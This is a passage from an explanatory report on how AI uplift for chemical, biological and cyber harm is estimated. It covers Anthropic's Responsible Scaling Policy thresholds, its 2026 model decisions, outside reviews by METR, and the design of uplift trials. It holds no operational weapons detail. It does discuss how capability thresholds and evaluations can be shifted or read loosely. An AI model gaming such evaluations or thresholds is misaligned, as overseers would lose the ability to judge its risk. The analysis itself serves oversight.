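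The best reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. In the worked example, the total of 1.2 added successes exceeded the regulator's limit of 0.6. Dividing any one head count by ten leaves the total above the limit:

| Head count divided by ten | Total added successes |
|---|---|
| Novices | 0.84 |
| Some training | 0.75 |
| Experts | 0.93 |

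So the conclusion that the model exceeds the limit would still hold despite a large mistake about any one group. It would not hold if a mistake affected all three, since halving every head count lowers the total to exactly 0.6. The conclusion that trained people add the most is much weaker, because it would be false if there were 30% more novices. A regulator could reasonably require safeguards on this evidence, but should not design them for trained people alone.

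Anterola and colleagues ran similar checks. They started from about $500 billion a year in existing cyber harm, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add over $13 billion in harm, far above the $1 billion they used as a reference point. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the two least skilled tiers, about $18 billion would still remain. But whether restricting access to trusted users would bring the added harm below $1 billion depended on the starting figure and on guesses about how well the restrictions work. The checks also did not vary other guesses, including how much AI increases the number of attacks.

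Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of total harm but still show the same safeguard preventing more of it, which can be enough to choose a safeguard. Matching results are less reassuring if both models rely on the same experts or omit the same kind of attack. Many models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

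New evidence can improve some of the guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as degrees of belief and updating them as results arrive. The laboratory trial was a good reason to lower the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks. No comparable trial can measure how many people would attempt a biological attack, so estimates of that number will rest on judgement for much longer.

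## Judging the thresholds developers use

AI developers publish safety policies that describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. To test a model against one of these thresholds, researchers have to know whose uplift counts, what the comparison condition is, which outcome matters, how large the uplift must be and what evidence would be sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies only some of this. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated AI research.

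| | Known weapons | Novel weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work counts | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Anthropic's own research effort |
| Comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Progress without much help from AI |
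| Outcome | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Designing and using a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The pace of progress in AI |
| Size | "Significantly help" | Replacing a specialist of whom the world has perhaps hundreds | Double |
| Deciding evidence | No fixed test | No fixed test | No fixed test |

Neither weapons threshold sets a number for how large the uplift must be, so even a fivefold increase in a one-in-a-million chance might count as significant help. In April Anthropic wrote that it measures chemical and biological uplift against the tools of 2023, but the policy gives that date only for the novel-weapons threshold, and only as an example.

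OpenAI's tier for novices measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, while Anthropic uses those of 2023. Suppose 20% of novices could complete a task with the 2021 tools, 25% with the 2023 tools and 40% with a new model. The model's uplift would be 20 percentage points by OpenAI's comparison and 15 by Anthropic's. If both companies set their threshold for adding safeguards at 18 points, only OpenAI would add them.

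Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If this kind of marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

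### A threshold that changed

Until May 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already crossed it, because they made such teams more productive in general. On May 26, Anthropic changed the wording so that a model has to replace scarce expertise, which is harder than helping a team that has it, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19.

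The old wording set a poor threshold, since even a good search engine might have crossed it. But Anthropic rewrote it after its models had arguably crossed it, and the change mattered for its next major model, Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to what the old wording described.

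Researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't choose a convenient one later. Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could get some of the same protection by publishing how its latest models would fare under the old and new versions.

### Decisions on individual models

Anthropic's published decisions in 2026 include these:

| Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons | AI research |
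|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Hard to tell, so safeguards applied | Not crossed | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Crossed | Not crossed, with some uncertainty | Low risk, with AI's contribution in line with the trend |
| Opus 5.5, September | Crossed | Not crossed | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |

For the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic had set numerical cut-offs for experts' ratings of the model's help, on a scale from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of the known-weapons level. Ratings of 4 from a third of the experts, and at least three of them, would suggest the novel-weapons level. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

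That is stronger evidence than the small panel might suggest. If none of 12 experts gives a 4, the share of similar experts who would is probably below about 22%, well short of a third. But the rule has a gap, because only two of the specialists worked on chemical weapons. Even if both had given the model a 4, they could not have reached the minimum of three by themselves.

Other tests also had cut-offs, and the results were mixed. Mythos Preview passed the cut-offs for two long virology tasks and a virology exam, but biologists using it averaged 4.3 critical failures in their written procedures, against a cut-off of below 1.8. Anthropic gave no rule for combining such results and said the overall decision involved judgement calls. An outsider can therefore check each result but can't work out which set of results would have changed the decision.

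Outside reviewers of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but they criticised how much the conclusion depended on a few people's opinions. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion on chemical and biological risk before release.

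For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The comparison is reasonable if those weaknesses would stop a weapons project. But Anthropic had been unsure about Mythos 5.1, and that uncertainty carries over to any model it judges by comparison.

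The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is harder to compare with the policy's threshold, which concerns whether a team could do without a world-leading specialist. Graders estimated that the model saved expert teams about 15 working days, but a model can save a team weeks without replacing a specialist. The low feasibility scores of the teams' plans are more relevant, and they are evidence against the model being able to replace one.

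A direct test would give every team the same harmless problem. Some teams would have a specialist and only 2023 models, and the others would have the new model but no specialist. If teams with a specialist succeeded half the time and teams with the new model 20% of the time, researchers would need about 40 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only hundreds of these specialists exist, so finding 40 would be very difficult. Anthropic understandably asks experts for ratings instead, but it could ask more of them.

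### Judgement or fixed numbers?

Anthropic dropped predefined tests in October 2024. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also gave up a fixed safety margin between current models and the thresholds, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

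Anthropic's experience since then partly supports this. Mythos Preview beat the top human performance level on every task in the company's automated AI research suite, yet Anthropic thought the model was still far from replacing its researchers. A policy that tied safeguards to those tasks would have triggered the safeguards too early.

However, outsiders cannot easily tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its earlier AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its current policy also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

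A developer could commit in advance to the people it will study, the comparison it will make and the largest uplift it will tolerate, since these need not change as models improve. Tests do become less informative as models improve, so the developer could leave that choice open and use the best test available each time.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause and likely to bring further acceleration.

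Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

In July Anthropic decided that uplift alone would not be enough to cross the threshold. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to 3-fold a year, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate, since 9-fold progress would otherwise take two years, but the threshold isn't crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and it sees less reason to expect one while progress is steady. That aim is sensible, but under this rule AI could become essential to the research long before the company crosses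 the threshold.

Even with a numerical threshold, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was accelerating research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

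METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

METR's longer assessment, published the same day, put the current rate of improvement at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. These figures are consistent with progress above or below the threshold. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check how much confidence it should add.

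Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra argues that to double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Algorithms might have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 once the easier ideas run out.

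Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement only weakly supports that figure, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up and the calculation depends on rough assumptions. But the calculation does show why doubling one programmer's output falls far short of doubling progress.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the threshold was probably not met under the replacement test.

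The words "or expect" in the AI research threshold are useful because they let a company act before the evidence is complete. The two weapons thresholds don't include them. Even when a model meets the AI research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence of a lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. But it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold.

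Outside tests of individual models do not replace that kind of review. METR (2026) said its evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

### Trials twice a year

Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that rigorous trials cannot keep up with product releases. Companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and developers launched four new frontier models during that trial. Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

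The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Much of that work would not have to be repeated, and adding another model to an existing trial is fairly easy.

The proposal assumes that a developer can at least partly reverse a release. If a trial finds too much uplift from a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. The proposal does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, or when even a few months of exposure could be disastrous.

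The wait could also be longer than six months. If a trial starts every six months and takes two months in the laboratory and another month to analyze, a model released just after a trial begins could go nine months without a result.

Righetti therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and early use gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5. The company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

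### Rewriting a vague threshold

The table turns Anthropic's known-weapons clause into something a trial could test. The numbers are examples, and a company or regulator would have to derive the real ones from how much added harm it would tolerate.

| Question | Anthropic's clause | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose uplift counts? | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Science students and graduates with under two weeks of laboratory experience, trained to use AI |
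| Which version of the model? | Not stated | The model without safety filters, with the best available tools |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | Web search without AI answers, plus a downloadable model from 2023 |
| For which outcome? | Obtaining and using a weapon | Finishing a harmless series of laboratory tasks that resembles the main steps |
| How large? | "Significantly help" | At least 10 percentage points |
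| What evidence decides? | Not stated | A registered trial, with the threshold treated as crossed unless the whole 95% interval is below 10 points |
| For how long? | Not stated | Six months, or until a clearly more capable model comes out |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this design, though its comparison group had no AI. The upper end of its interval for finishing all three core tasks was 7 points, so the mid-2025 models would have stayed below the threshold. If the outcome had been growing cells, the upper end would have been 28 points and the models would have crossed the threshold. They would also have crossed it if staying below had required ruling out a doubling of success at a typical task, because the interval for the pooled estimate across all five tasks extended to a 2.62-fold increase.

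The number of participants a developer needs depends on the true uplift. Suppose 7% of the comparison group finish the tasks. If the model adds nothing, a trial with about 100 people per group has an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below the 10-point limit. If the model adds 3 points, the trial needs about 250 people per group for the same chance.
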